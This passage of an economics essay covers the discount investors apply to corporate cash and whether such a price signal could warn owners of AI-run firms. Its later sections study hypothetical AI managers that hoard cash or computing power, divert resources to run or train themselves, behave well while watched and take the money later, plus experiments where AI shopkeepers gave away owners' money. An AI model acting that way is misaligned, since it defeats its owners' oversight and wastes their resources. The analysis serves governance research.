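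The discount is easier to see at companies with a lot of cash. If cash is half of a company's market value, a discount of 20 cents on the dollar is 10% of the share price. If a company has little besides cash and securities, an owner can compare the share price directly with the balance sheet.

### How many warnings would be false

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have managers who will waste their cash, and investors have just taken 4.7% off the price of each of those 100. An owner treats a company as suspect if its return is so low that only a tenth of well-run companies would do as badly. This rule flags 90 of the 900 well-run companies. With the 30% standard deviation from above, it flags 13 of the 100 wasteful ones. The probability that a flagged company is wasteful is therefore

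(0.10 × 0.13) / (0.10 × 0.13 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.126.

Before looking at the price, the owner would have put it at 10%.

| Evidence the owner uses | Wasteful companies flagged (of 100) | Well-run companies flagged (of 900) | False alarms among all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price, 20-cent discount | 13 | 90 | 87% |
| Share price, 60-cent discount | 21 | 90 | 81% |
| An invented test that catches 80% of wasteful companies | 80 | 90 | 53% |

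The last row might represent a careful reading of the cash-flow statement, past acquisitions and the rules for removing managers. Even with a test that good, more than half of the companies flagged are well run, because well-run companies are so much more common. If the test and the share price are independent evidence, a company flagged by both has a 54% chance of being wasteful, compared with 47% for one flagged by the better test alone. But both would flag only about 10 of the 100 wasteful companies.

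The harm from a false alarm depends on what the owner does next. Asking the board a question does little harm, but forcing a sound company to pay out money it will need in the next recession can do a lot. A rule based on cash alone would mistakenly flag firms like those Mikkelson and Partch studied, which did well despite their large reserves.

### Whether the price falls before the money is gone

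A discount is useful as a warning only if it appears while the firm still has the cash. Suppose a company has $100 million to spare, and investors think there is a 40% chance that its managers will spend it all on a business worth $50 million. The shares are already worth $20 million less than they would be if investors trusted the managers. Announcing the purchase would lower their value by another $30 million, while announcing a payout would raise it by $20 million.

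The fall on announcement therefore measures how much of the $50 million investors had not already priced in. If they had been certain of the purchase, the price would already have fallen by the full amount and would not have moved on the day.

In practice, share prices do move on the day a bid is announced. Harford's cash-rich bidders lost value. Erel, Jang and colleagues (2019) studied 47,378 acquisitions from 36 countries between 1997 and 2014 and found lower announcement returns for buyers that held more cash. *Corporate Governance and Acquirer Returns* reports lower announcement returns at US buyers with more antitakeover provisions. Investors knew about the cash and the provisions before these bids, so if the low returns reflect waste, investors had not fully allowed for it. Lie and Liu dispute that reading because they found lower returns for cash-rich buyers only when the buyers paid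 partly in shares.

Some of the loss comes even later. In the 2,226 US acquisitions that Oler studied, investors were slow to react to the buyer's cash, which Oler attributes to their limited attention. Companies rarely mention their cash balance when they announce a purchase, and accounting textbooks usually treat more cash as good. Investors react when poor profits appear in the accounts, after the company has spent the money.

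Oler tested a trading strategy based on how the buyer paid, whether the bid was hostile and how much cash the buyer held. It earned an abnormal return of 20.5% a year, compared with 11.1% without the information on cash. If share prices had fully reflected the warning in the buyer's cash balance when the bid was announced, including that balance in the strategy would not have raised the return.

Other waste never produces an announcement. *Does Corporate Governance Matter More for High Financial Slack Firms?* finds that after US states passed antitakeover laws, operating and stock market performance suffered more at firms with plenty of spare money. Those firms did not invest more, but they became worse at controlling their costs. Baker's later rerun of standard tests found little effect from such laws, so this result may not hold up. But costs that creep up over several years would be harder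 for an owner to notice than a bad takeover, and the fall in share price would not come on a single day.

### Firms that keep excess cash for years

An owner can also wait and see whether the cash gets used. Lee and Powell, in *Excess cash holdings and shareholder value*, studied how long Australian companies kept excess cash. They estimated normal cash separately for each industry and counted a company as having excess cash only if its cash was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the predicted level. Of the 403 companies that met this test in some year, 276 never met it two years in a row. The other 127 kept an excess for at least two consecutive years, and 49 of them for at least three.

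Ansell, a diversified industrial company, had excess cash every year from 1995 to 2001. It held over $1 billion on average, while the model predicted $280 million.

Lee and Powell then ran Faulkender and Wang's regression on each group. An extra dollar was worth $1.30 to shareholders at companies that held excess cash only temporarily, $1.09 at companies that had held it for at least two years and $0.76 at companies that had held it for at least three. The formulas printed beside these results, which use the whole sample's average cash and debt, give $1.71, $1.16 and $0.87. In both versions, the dollar is worth less the longer a company has held excess cash, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The regression has the same weaknesses here as in the US, and the last group has only 49 companies.

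Share returns show the same pattern. Lee and Powell matched each company with one of similar size in the same industry that had no excess cash. Over three years, companies with a temporary excess beat their matches by 57 percentage points, while those with a lasting excess did slightly worse than theirs. When the matches were based on the market-to-book ratio, companies with a lasting excess trailed by 43 points, although that result is only marginally significant.

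These differences took three years to appear, which limits their use as a warning to owners. One year after a company first showed an excess, the average return was 18% in the lasting group and 20% in the passing group, a gap that chance could easily explain. Nobody could have known then which group a company would end up in, because the classification depends on what the company did later. Some companies in the passing group may have done well because they had found good projects for the money, so part of the difference may come from those projects.

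The companies whose excess cash lasted did not look badly run either. Their median market-to-book ratio was 1.51, compared with 1.17 for companies without excess cash, so an owner looking for a low valuation would have passed over most of this group. They also had larger, steadier cash flows and paid higher dividends.

How much an owner should worry about three years of excess cash also depends on how quickly firms normally correct it. Lee and Powell estimate that Australian companies close about 70% of the gap to their target cash level each year, which would leave only 3% of a one-time excess after three years. In Opler and colleagues' sample, US firms closed between 21% and 33% a year, which would leave 30% to 49%. The study summarised by the CFA Institute suggests that corrections are slow because too little cash costs a firm more than too much. Three years of excess cash is therefore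 weaker evidence against a US company's managers than against an Australian one's.

Lee and Powell interpret their results as a sign of agency costs. Mikkelson and Partch's results were more favourable, but Lee and Powell argue that good operating performance need not benefit shareholders who had already paid for it in the share price. Both studies could be right, because a company can keep earning good profits from its business while its shareholders earn too little on its large deposits.

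### Organizations whose value anyone can check

When a firm owns little besides cash and traded securities, its owners can measure the discount by subtracting the market value of its shares from the value of its net assets. Closed-end funds are the oldest example. They sell a fixed number of shares, invest the money in other companies' securities and regularly publish what those securities are worth. Investors who want to leave must sell their shares to someone else, often for less than the underlying securities are worth.

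That gap can arise without misconduct. If a fund pays its manager 1% of its assets every year and its shareholders 4%, the manager receives a fifth of everything the fund ever pays out. Unless the manager's choices beat the market, the shares are worth 20% less than the assets. Specialised investors look for large gaps, buy the shares and press for a vote to close the fund or let shareholders redeem at full value. If they win, the gap disappears.

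Crypto organizations gave similar investors an opportunity in 2023. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its money on a blockchain, where anyone can see it, and lets the holders of its tokens vote on how to use it. Rook was a DAO whose software helped users of the Ethereum blockchain avoid fees. In *That's Our 2 Satoshis*, Dorman and Woodard (2023), of the crypto investment firm Arca, put Rook's treasury at $50 million and the market value of its tokens at $13 million, so investors were paying 26 cents for each dollar in the treasury. Most of the money was in ether and coins pegged to the dollar, so it was not hard to value.

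Rook's token holders had reasons to expect little of the project's cash. The team was spending $6.9 million a year while the volume through its software fell from $41 million in the third quarter of 2022 to about $9 million in the first quarter of 2023. The holders could vote, but three of the five people who reviewed proposals worked on the project, and they said they would reject a plan to dissolve the DAO. The holders had not been vigilant themselves. Gilbert reports in *Ethereum Project Rook is About to be Splintered* that they had voted unanimously the year before to strip the token of every use except voting.

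In March 2023 the management proposed to split the organization and leave token holders with a quarter of the treasury, almost exactly the share that the token price had implied. After weeks of argument with a group of activist investors, the team agreed to give up almost 60% of the treasury and kept the rest, along with the software and any future revenue. CoinDesk's *ROOK Investors Aim to 'Rage Quit'* (2023) reported that the token had tripled to $42 by the time of the vote on paying out the money. Nelson (2023), in *ROOK Token Holders Poised to Collect $25M Payout*, put the amount available to holders at about $25 million.

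The payout had its own agency problem. Unchained reported that the people running it had taken tokens that holders handed in and sold them for more than $450,000. They said they did this to get more value for holders.

Aragon, which makes software for running DAOs, had a smaller gap, but the disagreement about what it meant was more serious. A Swiss association controlled the project's treasury, which had grown from about $25 million raised in 2017 because its ether had risen in value. In June 2022 token holders voted to put the treasury under their own control. The association made its first transfer, of $300,000, in May 2023, and on the same day banned several people who had asked about the delay. DL News' *Aragon's $200m activist battle ignites DAO debate* put the association's assets at $186 million and the tokens at just above $124 million, or 67 cents per dollar of assets. It quoted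 Dorman, whose firm was among the activists, describing the gap as the market's judgment that Aragon was not "a proper steward of those assets".

The Aragon association argued instead that its token was for taking part in governance and had never been a financial claim, so its price had no reason to match the treasury. It described the activists as raiders and held back further transfers, saying that its duty was to the project's mission and to the people who built on its software. Arca's *Aragon Open Letter* (2023) replied that holders had approved the transfer and that Arca wanted buybacks, not a dissolution.

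Both explanations fit a price of 67 cents. The price reflected how much of the treasury investors expected to reach token holders, and they would have expected less than all of it whether the association wasted the money or spent it faithfully on its mission. Even with an exact measure of the discount, a token holder could not know which was the cause.

In November 2023 the Aragon Association decided to dissolve, and it did not put the decision to a vote, citing legal risks. It offered holders of its ANT token 86,343 ether, which The Block valued at $155 million. Aragon conceded that a "volatile gap" between the treasury and the token's value had put its mission in jeopardy. After the announcement, the token was trading close to its redemption value, according to The Defiant's *Aragon Association Dissolves and Returns $115M to ANT Holders*.

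In both cases the discount led to action mostly because outsiders could profit by buying tokens cheaply and campaigning for a payout. Someone who sold Rook tokens at $14 in March, taking the low price as a warning, would have missed the rise to $42. Both campaigns ended with the money leaving the organization, which was better for holders who wanted cash than for those who wanted the software.

### Apple and Japan

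Apple had $137 billion in cash and securities in early 2013, and few people thought it was badly run. David Einhorn, whose hedge fund Greenlight Capital owned Apple shares, wanted the company to issue preferred shares paying a perpetual 4% dividend. Apple refused in September 2012, and Einhorn later sued over a proposal that would have made such shares harder to issue. In a letter quoted in *Greenlight sues Apple, with eye on cash pile* (2013), he said that a better policy would unlock "hundreds of dollars of value per share".

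Apple had about 940 million shares, so its cash came to roughly $146 per share. Even if investors had valued that cash at nothing, paying it out would have added no more than $146 per share. Einhorn's higher figure could be right only if investors also paid more for Apple's profits once the company distributed them as a dependable dividend.

The share price did not help settle the matter. At $459.50 a share, a discount of 20 cents on each dollar of cash would have lowered Apple's value by about 6%. Ogg (2013), in *Apple Earnings Dwarfed by $100 Billion for Dividends and Buybacks by 2015*, reported that the shares had fallen almost 25% that year by late April, while the main US indexes had risen by more than 10%. Lower profit explains at least part of the fall, since Fortune (2013) reported that profit was down more than 18% on the year before. Much of Apple's cash was abroad, and the US tax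 due on bringing it home would have justified some discount whoever managed the company.

A judge ruled for Einhorn in February, though Elmer-DeWitt (2013) thought the dispute had shed no light on what Apple would do with the money. Greenlight then dropped the suit (Carrier Management, 2013). In April, Apple (2013) announced that it would return $100 billion to shareholders by the end of 2015, $55 billion more than it had planned a year earlier, and raised its buyback from $10 billion to $60 billion. Two years later, Apple (2015) raised the total to $200 billion by March 2017. It never issued the preferred shares. Like Chrysler's board, Apple's board paid out more under pressure and kept control of the policy. Einhorn had noticed the cash by reading the balance sheet.

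Japan applied pressure to a whole market. Many Japanese companies had accumulated cash for decades, and by 2022 about half of those in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's top tier had a market value below the accounting value of their net assets. In March 2023 the exchange asked companies on its two main markets to explain how they would improve their returns on capital and share prices, and from January 2024 it published a list of those that had answered. Many of them announced larger dividends and buybacks. Share prices also rose strongly, but profits were growing and the yen was weak, so the campaign can account for only part of the rise.

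A market value below book value is a crude test for excess cash, because a steelmaker with outdated mills can fail it without having any spare cash. But the exchange asked only for an explanation, which a company with a good reason for its low price or large reserve could give. A company flagged by mistake had to write a few pages of disclosure, whereas at Rook and Aragon the activists' success ended the holders' connection with the project.

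## Whether a discount would warn the principals of AI-run firms

Investors in Chrysler, Apple and Rook could guess what the people running them wanted, such as a bigger company, a safe job or next year's fees. Investors may have less evidence about the aims of an AI-run firm. For a discount on such a firm's cash to warn the people the firm is supposed to work for, six premises would have to be true.

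1. Independent outsiders trade the firm's shares.
2. Whatever the firm has to spare is visible as cash.
3. Its AI managers want something that costs the owners money.
4. When the firm drifts from human direction, its owners lose.
5. Investors can tell what the managers will do, even if the managers behave well while people watch.
6. The price falls while people can still act on it.

The studies of the governance discount all concern human managers, so applying their results to AI is an inference. All six premises also have to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%.

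### Outsiders trade the shares

Most AI-run firms so far are experiments. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems in real businesses, has put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon formally employs the shop's two full-time workers. Outside investors do not trade shares in either business.

Large AI-run firms seem most likely to emerge among the companies that build the leading models. People still manage those companies, but their ownership shows what kind of share an outsider could buy. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. A company owned by its seven founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic warns in its filing that the public shareholders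 "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A trust that exists to protect the company's mission elects four of the seven directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, in a class of shares that has no vote on general matters.

Outsiders can still price shares that carry weak voting rights. A non-voting share has the same claim on profits as a voting one, and its price can fall just as far if investors expect waste. Voting rights matter when someone has to act on the price.

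It is less clear that the outsiders are independent. Seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the public offering, and five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity. If a chip supplier owns 1% of a customer that wastes $1 billion on the supplier's chips, the supplier loses $10 million as a shareholder but gains $500 million as a seller, assuming a 50% margin. It therefore has no reason to complain or to sell its shares. Public investors sell no chips, however, and they do most of the trading.

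Some AI developers are parts of larger companies. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in 2026 with Elon Musk holding nearly 85% control, according to *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026). If xAI made up a tenth of SpaceX's value and investors marked it down by 20% because they distrusted its managers, SpaceX's shares would fall by 2%, and nobody could tell from the price which part of the company had caused the drop.

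OpenAI filed confidential papers for a share listing in June 2026. It had not decided when to go ahead, explaining that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and held equity and share rights in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Valuations of private companies usually come from appraisers or the last funding round, and they can go unchanged for months while the managers' behavior changes.

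A nonprofit run by AI systems would have no shares, so it would have no share price to show a discount. Token prices can sometimes show one instead, as they did at Rook and Aragon, but only if holders expect to receive some of the money. The owner of an AI-run subsidiary could create a share price by selling a tenth of the firm to the public, but this would help only if the firm were big enough for an analyst to profit from studying it.

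### The surplus is visible as cash

Anthropic's accounts show how little a cash balance can reveal at an AI company. Zinner reports that the company expected its share sales to raise about $117 billion after fees. A model of normal cash like the Opler regression leaves out contracts and next year's spending, so it would probably count much of that money as excess. But Anthropic had also committed to about $900 billion of future payments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026.

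Some of the $117 billion replaced money that Anthropic could already have drawn on. Google's purchase of $10 billion of stock reduced the financing it had agreed to provide by the same amount, and AMD's purchase of $2.5 billion also reduced its promised financing by that amount. The two deals added $12.5 billion to Anthropic's cash without changing the total the two suppliers had promised, although Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions to get that $12.5 billion.

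A 20-cent discount on each of the 117 billion dollars would also be hard to see. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a market value of roughly $1.5 trillion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. The discount would lower the share price by less than 2%, while the shares rose about 7% that day alone, from near their offer price of $83.

An AI-run firm with $300 million to spare could keep it in Treasury bills, or it could buy chips or pay for three years of computing in advance. A human manager gets little from chips unless the firm sells them or uses them to grow. An AI manager might use them directly, to run more copies of itself or to train its successor. Myers and Rajan's argument that liquid assets are the easiest to divert may apply less to AI managers, because they could divert computing power without selling it first.

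Investors would struggle to spot a discount on assets such as prepaid computing or a firm's own models. A dollar of Treasury bills is worth a dollar to anyone, so a value of 80 cents needs explaining. A dollar of prepaid computing may be worth 50 cents next year if a better chip arrives, or two dollars if capacity is scarce. The firm's own models may have no market price. Researchers could use the non-cash assets term in Faulkender and Wang's regression to estimate what investors pay for a dollar of computing, but they would have no benchmark for the result.

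Purchases of chips appear in the cash-flow statement, so an owner who reads it would notice if computing costs doubled while sales stayed flat. The statement is a better check than the share price for this kind of surplus. Some AI-run firms will also keep ordinary cash, because they have to pay wages, taxes and electricity bills.

### The managers want something that costs the owners money

The structural model that Dasgupta and colleagues fitted to US companies can make this premise more precise. If all terms are multiplied by the manager's stake, her gain in one year is

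κd + (ξ + s)(1 − τ)π + s[1 + r(1 − τ)]h.

Here *d* is the money the firm distributes to investors, *π* its operating profit and *h* its cash. The manager owns a share *κ* of the firm, receives a fraction *ξ* of its profit as a bonus, and diverts a fraction *s* of its profit and cash. The tax rate is *τ* and the interest rate *r*. The bonus and the diverted profit give her a reason to want a bigger firm. The diverted cash gives her a reason to hold more cash, while her ownership share gives her a reason to pay cash out.

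An AI manager that owns no shares, earns no bonus and takes nothing has *κ*, *ξ* and *s* all equal to zero. In the model, its gain is then zero whatever it does, so it has no more reason to pay out $100 million than to keep it or buy a restaurant chain. The zeros therefore don't imply that it is honest, and its aims have to come from its training and instructions.

The three letters can still serve as weights on what the AI cares about: *κ* for money reaching its owners, *ξ* for profit or growth, and *s* for resources under its control. Only the ratios between them affect its decisions. Dasgupta and colleagues wrote the model for human executives, so the AI version is a thought experiment that uses the paper's estimates for comparison.

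If the AI's only goal is payouts, its owners lose none of a retained dollar to misuse, compared with 1.3 cents under the average human manager.

An AI instructed mainly to pursue growth will invest more than is best for the owners. The human manager's *ξ* is about 18% of her *κ*, and the bonus costs shareholders 0.85 cents per retained dollar. If that ratio were ten times as large and the firm's choices stayed the same, shareholders would lose about 8.5 cents per retained dollar. The true loss could be quite different, because the AI would also change how much the firm invests.

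It takes much less to make an AI hoard cash. Keeping a dollar inside the firm for a year costs shareholders only about 0.24 cents in extra tax, and the average human manager gains less than that from keeping it. An AI that valued a year's control over a dollar at 0.25 cents, just above the tax cost, would keep every dollar it could. It could therefore build up a very large reserve because of a preference too weak to notice in any one decision.

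An AI running a firm could prefer to hold excess cash without anything like greed. If it is instructed to keep the business alive, it has the same precautionary motive as a cautious chief executive, and perhaps nobody has told it how much cash is enough.

### What AI managers have done with money

Experiments give some idea of what AI managers do, although most of their losses came from mistakes. The manager of Andon's café, an agent named Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to make a profit. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in its first weeks, from mid-April 2026, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon employee blamed Mona's limited memory, which lost earlier orders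 once they dropped out of the text it could process. By November the café was still not profitable. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that on many days the cost of running Mona matched or exceeded revenue.

An outsider who saw only the accounts might mistake the gloves for empire building, though the cause was forgetfulness. The cost of running Mona looks more like a perquisite, because the firm pays for its manager's own operation. Nothing in the reports suggests that Mona tried to increase that cost.

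Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Anthropic and Andon set up in Anthropic's offices, run by a version of Claude. It lost money in its first phase, partly because employees talked Claude into selling goods at a loss. Better tools, newer models and stricter procedures largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic also gave Claude an AI chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the revenue entirely.

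Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the AI models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. That aim costs the owners money, which supports the premise, but the model has no variable for it. The manager gave the owner's money to whoever asked, but took nothing for itself and did not try to expand the shop.

Simulations have also produced behaviour that resembles hoarding. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an AI runs an invented software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. It sets prices, buys advertising and funds research, but cannot see how satisfied its customers are. Only three models ended above the starting balance in their best runs, and none beat a simple program with fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became more passive once it had a cash cushion. Claude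 Opus 4.7 cut spending early to preserve its cash.

However, the test scores each AI on the cash it holds at the end and gives it no way to pay owners. A manager scored this way would hoard cash regardless of its own preferences, so the result mainly shows that an AI's caution can come from the target people give it.

Newer models behaved similarly with real money. Andon gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and let them run for 77 hours from November 30, 2026. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra ranked first by profit, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It had spent only $65 per business on advertising. Three days is too short to tell whether Astra was wise to spend so little or simply failed to try.

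*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models as the finance chief of a simulated company for up to 132 months. Each month the AI can close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. The money takes one to six months to arrive and may be only 70% of what the AI asked for, so it has to act well before the cash runs out. Across eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted the full period, and a small model did significantly better than one about 44 times its size. The AI finance chiefs would have served their owners better by keeping more cash in reserve.

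The experiments judged the AI managers on profit, cash or survival. None tested whether an AI would hand back spare cash, though Jensen's theory is about firms that have it. The experiments do show that AI managers can lose owners' money without having any aim that a shareholder would call selfish. Investors would discount cash for that reason too, because a dollar wasted by mistake is worth as little as one wasted on purpose. But owners would need to know whether the waste came from mistakes or from a wrong aim, because newer models may make fewer mistakes but a wrong aim may persist.

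### Drift from human direction costs the owners money

An AI-run firm affects people other than its shareholders. Suppose an AI-run electricity company spends $10 million on lobbying and wins a rule that raises its value by $60 million and costs its customers $200 million. No person planned or approved the campaign. The company's shares gain a net $50 million, so anyone who relied on the price would conclude that things were going well.

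In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) examine this kind of harm across a whole society. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's participation. Companies that replace people with AI gain economic power and have an incentive to use it to shape policy and public opinion in favor of more replacement. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or plotting with others. They also argue that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

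If they are right, a firm can become more valuable to its shareholders as it does less for everyone else. Its AI managers would then have a large *κ* but create no agency cost in Jensen's sense. Shareholders would value a retained dollar at a dollar, or more if the firm could use it to win further advantages.

A low share price can also mislead. Anthropic put the 846.8 million shares in its own Public Benefit Fund, and its trust exists to protect a mission other than profit. If such a company gave up profitable business for safety, investors might mark down its shares because it was doing what it had promised. Aragon's association made a similar argument to defend the low price of its token.

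The premise is stronger if the drift eventually harms owners too, for instance because the AI managers stop paying them. Share prices can reflect distant events. If investors require 8% a year and expect payouts to grow by 3%, payouts more than 20 years off make up 39% of today's price. A 10% chance that the firm will pay its owners nothing after that date should therefore lower the price by 3.9%. That drop is a real signal, but ordinary news moves most share prices by far more in a year.

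*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, people's work would stay valuable for longer, and firms would have more reason to look after their workers and customers. The interests of shareholders and the public might then stay closer, which would make the share price a better guide. But these interests have often conflicted at firms run by people, as disputes over pollution show.

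### Investors are not deceived

Suppose there are 1,000 AI-run firms, and in 100 of them the managers would take the cash once nobody could stop them. Until then, all 1,000 behave identically. Investors who know the proportion but can't identify the 100 firms take ten cents off each dollar of cash at every firm. The discount is correct on average, but the owners of any one firm can't use it to learn whether their own managers would take the cash.

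In the model by Couzoff and colleagues, a selfish manager pays out just enough cash to keep shareholders from dismissing him, so steady payouts could come from either an honest manager or a selfish one. A competent AI that planned to take the money later could even look better than an honest one that had just made a bad purchase, such as 3,000 rubber gloves.

Different firms might also run on the same AI model. Dasgupta and colleagues' assumption that every firm has the same kind of manager describes people poorly, but it would fit thousands of copies of one system much better. Investors would then face a 10% chance that all 1,000 managers were untrustworthy, and they would still take ten cents off each dollar. If they learned something worrying, every price would fall together, and a method that compares a share's return with that of similar shares would show nothing unusual. Owners would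 have to compare the prices of AI-run firms as a group with those of firms run by people.

The case for trusting investors is that they profit from finding problems. One trader with good evidence and enough money can lower a company's share price by betting against the shares, and suppliers, auditors and former employees may have useful information. AI systems could also help investors. Oler found that investors paid too little attention to how much cash an acquiring company held, and software that reads every balance sheet would be less likely to miss it.

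However, AI traders could share the AI managers' errors. Anthropic noted that its AI chief executive had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper it supervised, which is unsurprising because both ran on the same model. If many traders relied on the model that ran the firm, they might accept the same bad reasoning, and having many of them would add little independent checking. An AI manager could also learn how AI traders read company reports and write its reports to suit them.

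In Han and colleagues' simulation, the finance chief gets an accurate picture of the company only by closing the books, which uses up its one action for the month. The finance chief therefore decides when accurate accounts exist. Real companies have fixed reporting dates and outside auditors, and owners of AI-run firms would need both more than they would need a share price.

### The price falls in time

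A discount that reflects hoarding appears late. Suppose an AI manager puts a dollar into Treasury bills and wastes none of it, but pays nothing out unless the owners force it to. With the interest and tax rates in Dasgupta and colleagues' model, and no tax on the payout, the dollar's value depends on how likely the owners are to force a payout.

| Chance each year that the owners get the dollar out | Value of the dollar to shareholders |
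|---|---|
| 10% | $0.98 |
| 1% | $0.81 |
| 0.1% | $0.30 |

While owners have a reasonable chance of getting the money, the discount is two cents on the dollar, which nobody would notice. When it reaches 19 cents, investors expect to wait a century on average for the money. The price would fall noticeably only after investors had concluded that the owners were close to losing control.

If investors expect the AI to spend the cash badly, the discount can appear before it does so. That expectation is more plausible for AI managers that favour growth than for those that favour reserves.

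Someone must also be able to act on the warning. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, partly because the people with money in the company opposed it.

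At Anthropic, a fall in the share price would not give public shareholders enough votes to do much. The founders' share of the votes follows the public vote only if most of the founders cannot agree, and it disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust could act on a low price without buying any shares, because it elects most of the board. But existing trustees choose new ones, so the trust would act only if people whom shareholders did not appoint took the low price as a warning.

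Sonnenfeld and Tian see an advantage in concentrated control. They think the danger agency theorists feared came from scattered shareholders who left hired managers unchecked, and that a controlling shareholder provides the missing check. A controller who distrusted an AI manager could indeed replace it in an afternoon, but no one else could replace it if the controller trusted it.

In Couzoff and colleagues' model, owners tolerate less excess cash when dismissing a manager costs them less. Switching to a different AI model could cost far less than replacing a chief executive, but the cost would rise as employees lost the knowledge to run the firm, or if every available AI model had the same fault.

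In Anthropic's shop, people caught problems by reading the AI managers' messages. Both managers were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that US law bans such deals. When the shopkeeper accepted a staff member as the elected chief executive, the people overseeing the project had to take back control. The shopkeeper also could not pay for its own purchases, so a person checked each one. Those safeguards were easy to provide because the shop was small and its owners were nearby.

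Suppliers may have more power over a large AI-run firm than its shareholders do. Zinner notes that Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. An AI-run firm cannot operate without computing power, so a supplier with similar rights could stop it quickly, whatever its share price. There is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic. A supplier would also have little reason to cut off a firm that paid its bills, even if it wasted its owners' money.
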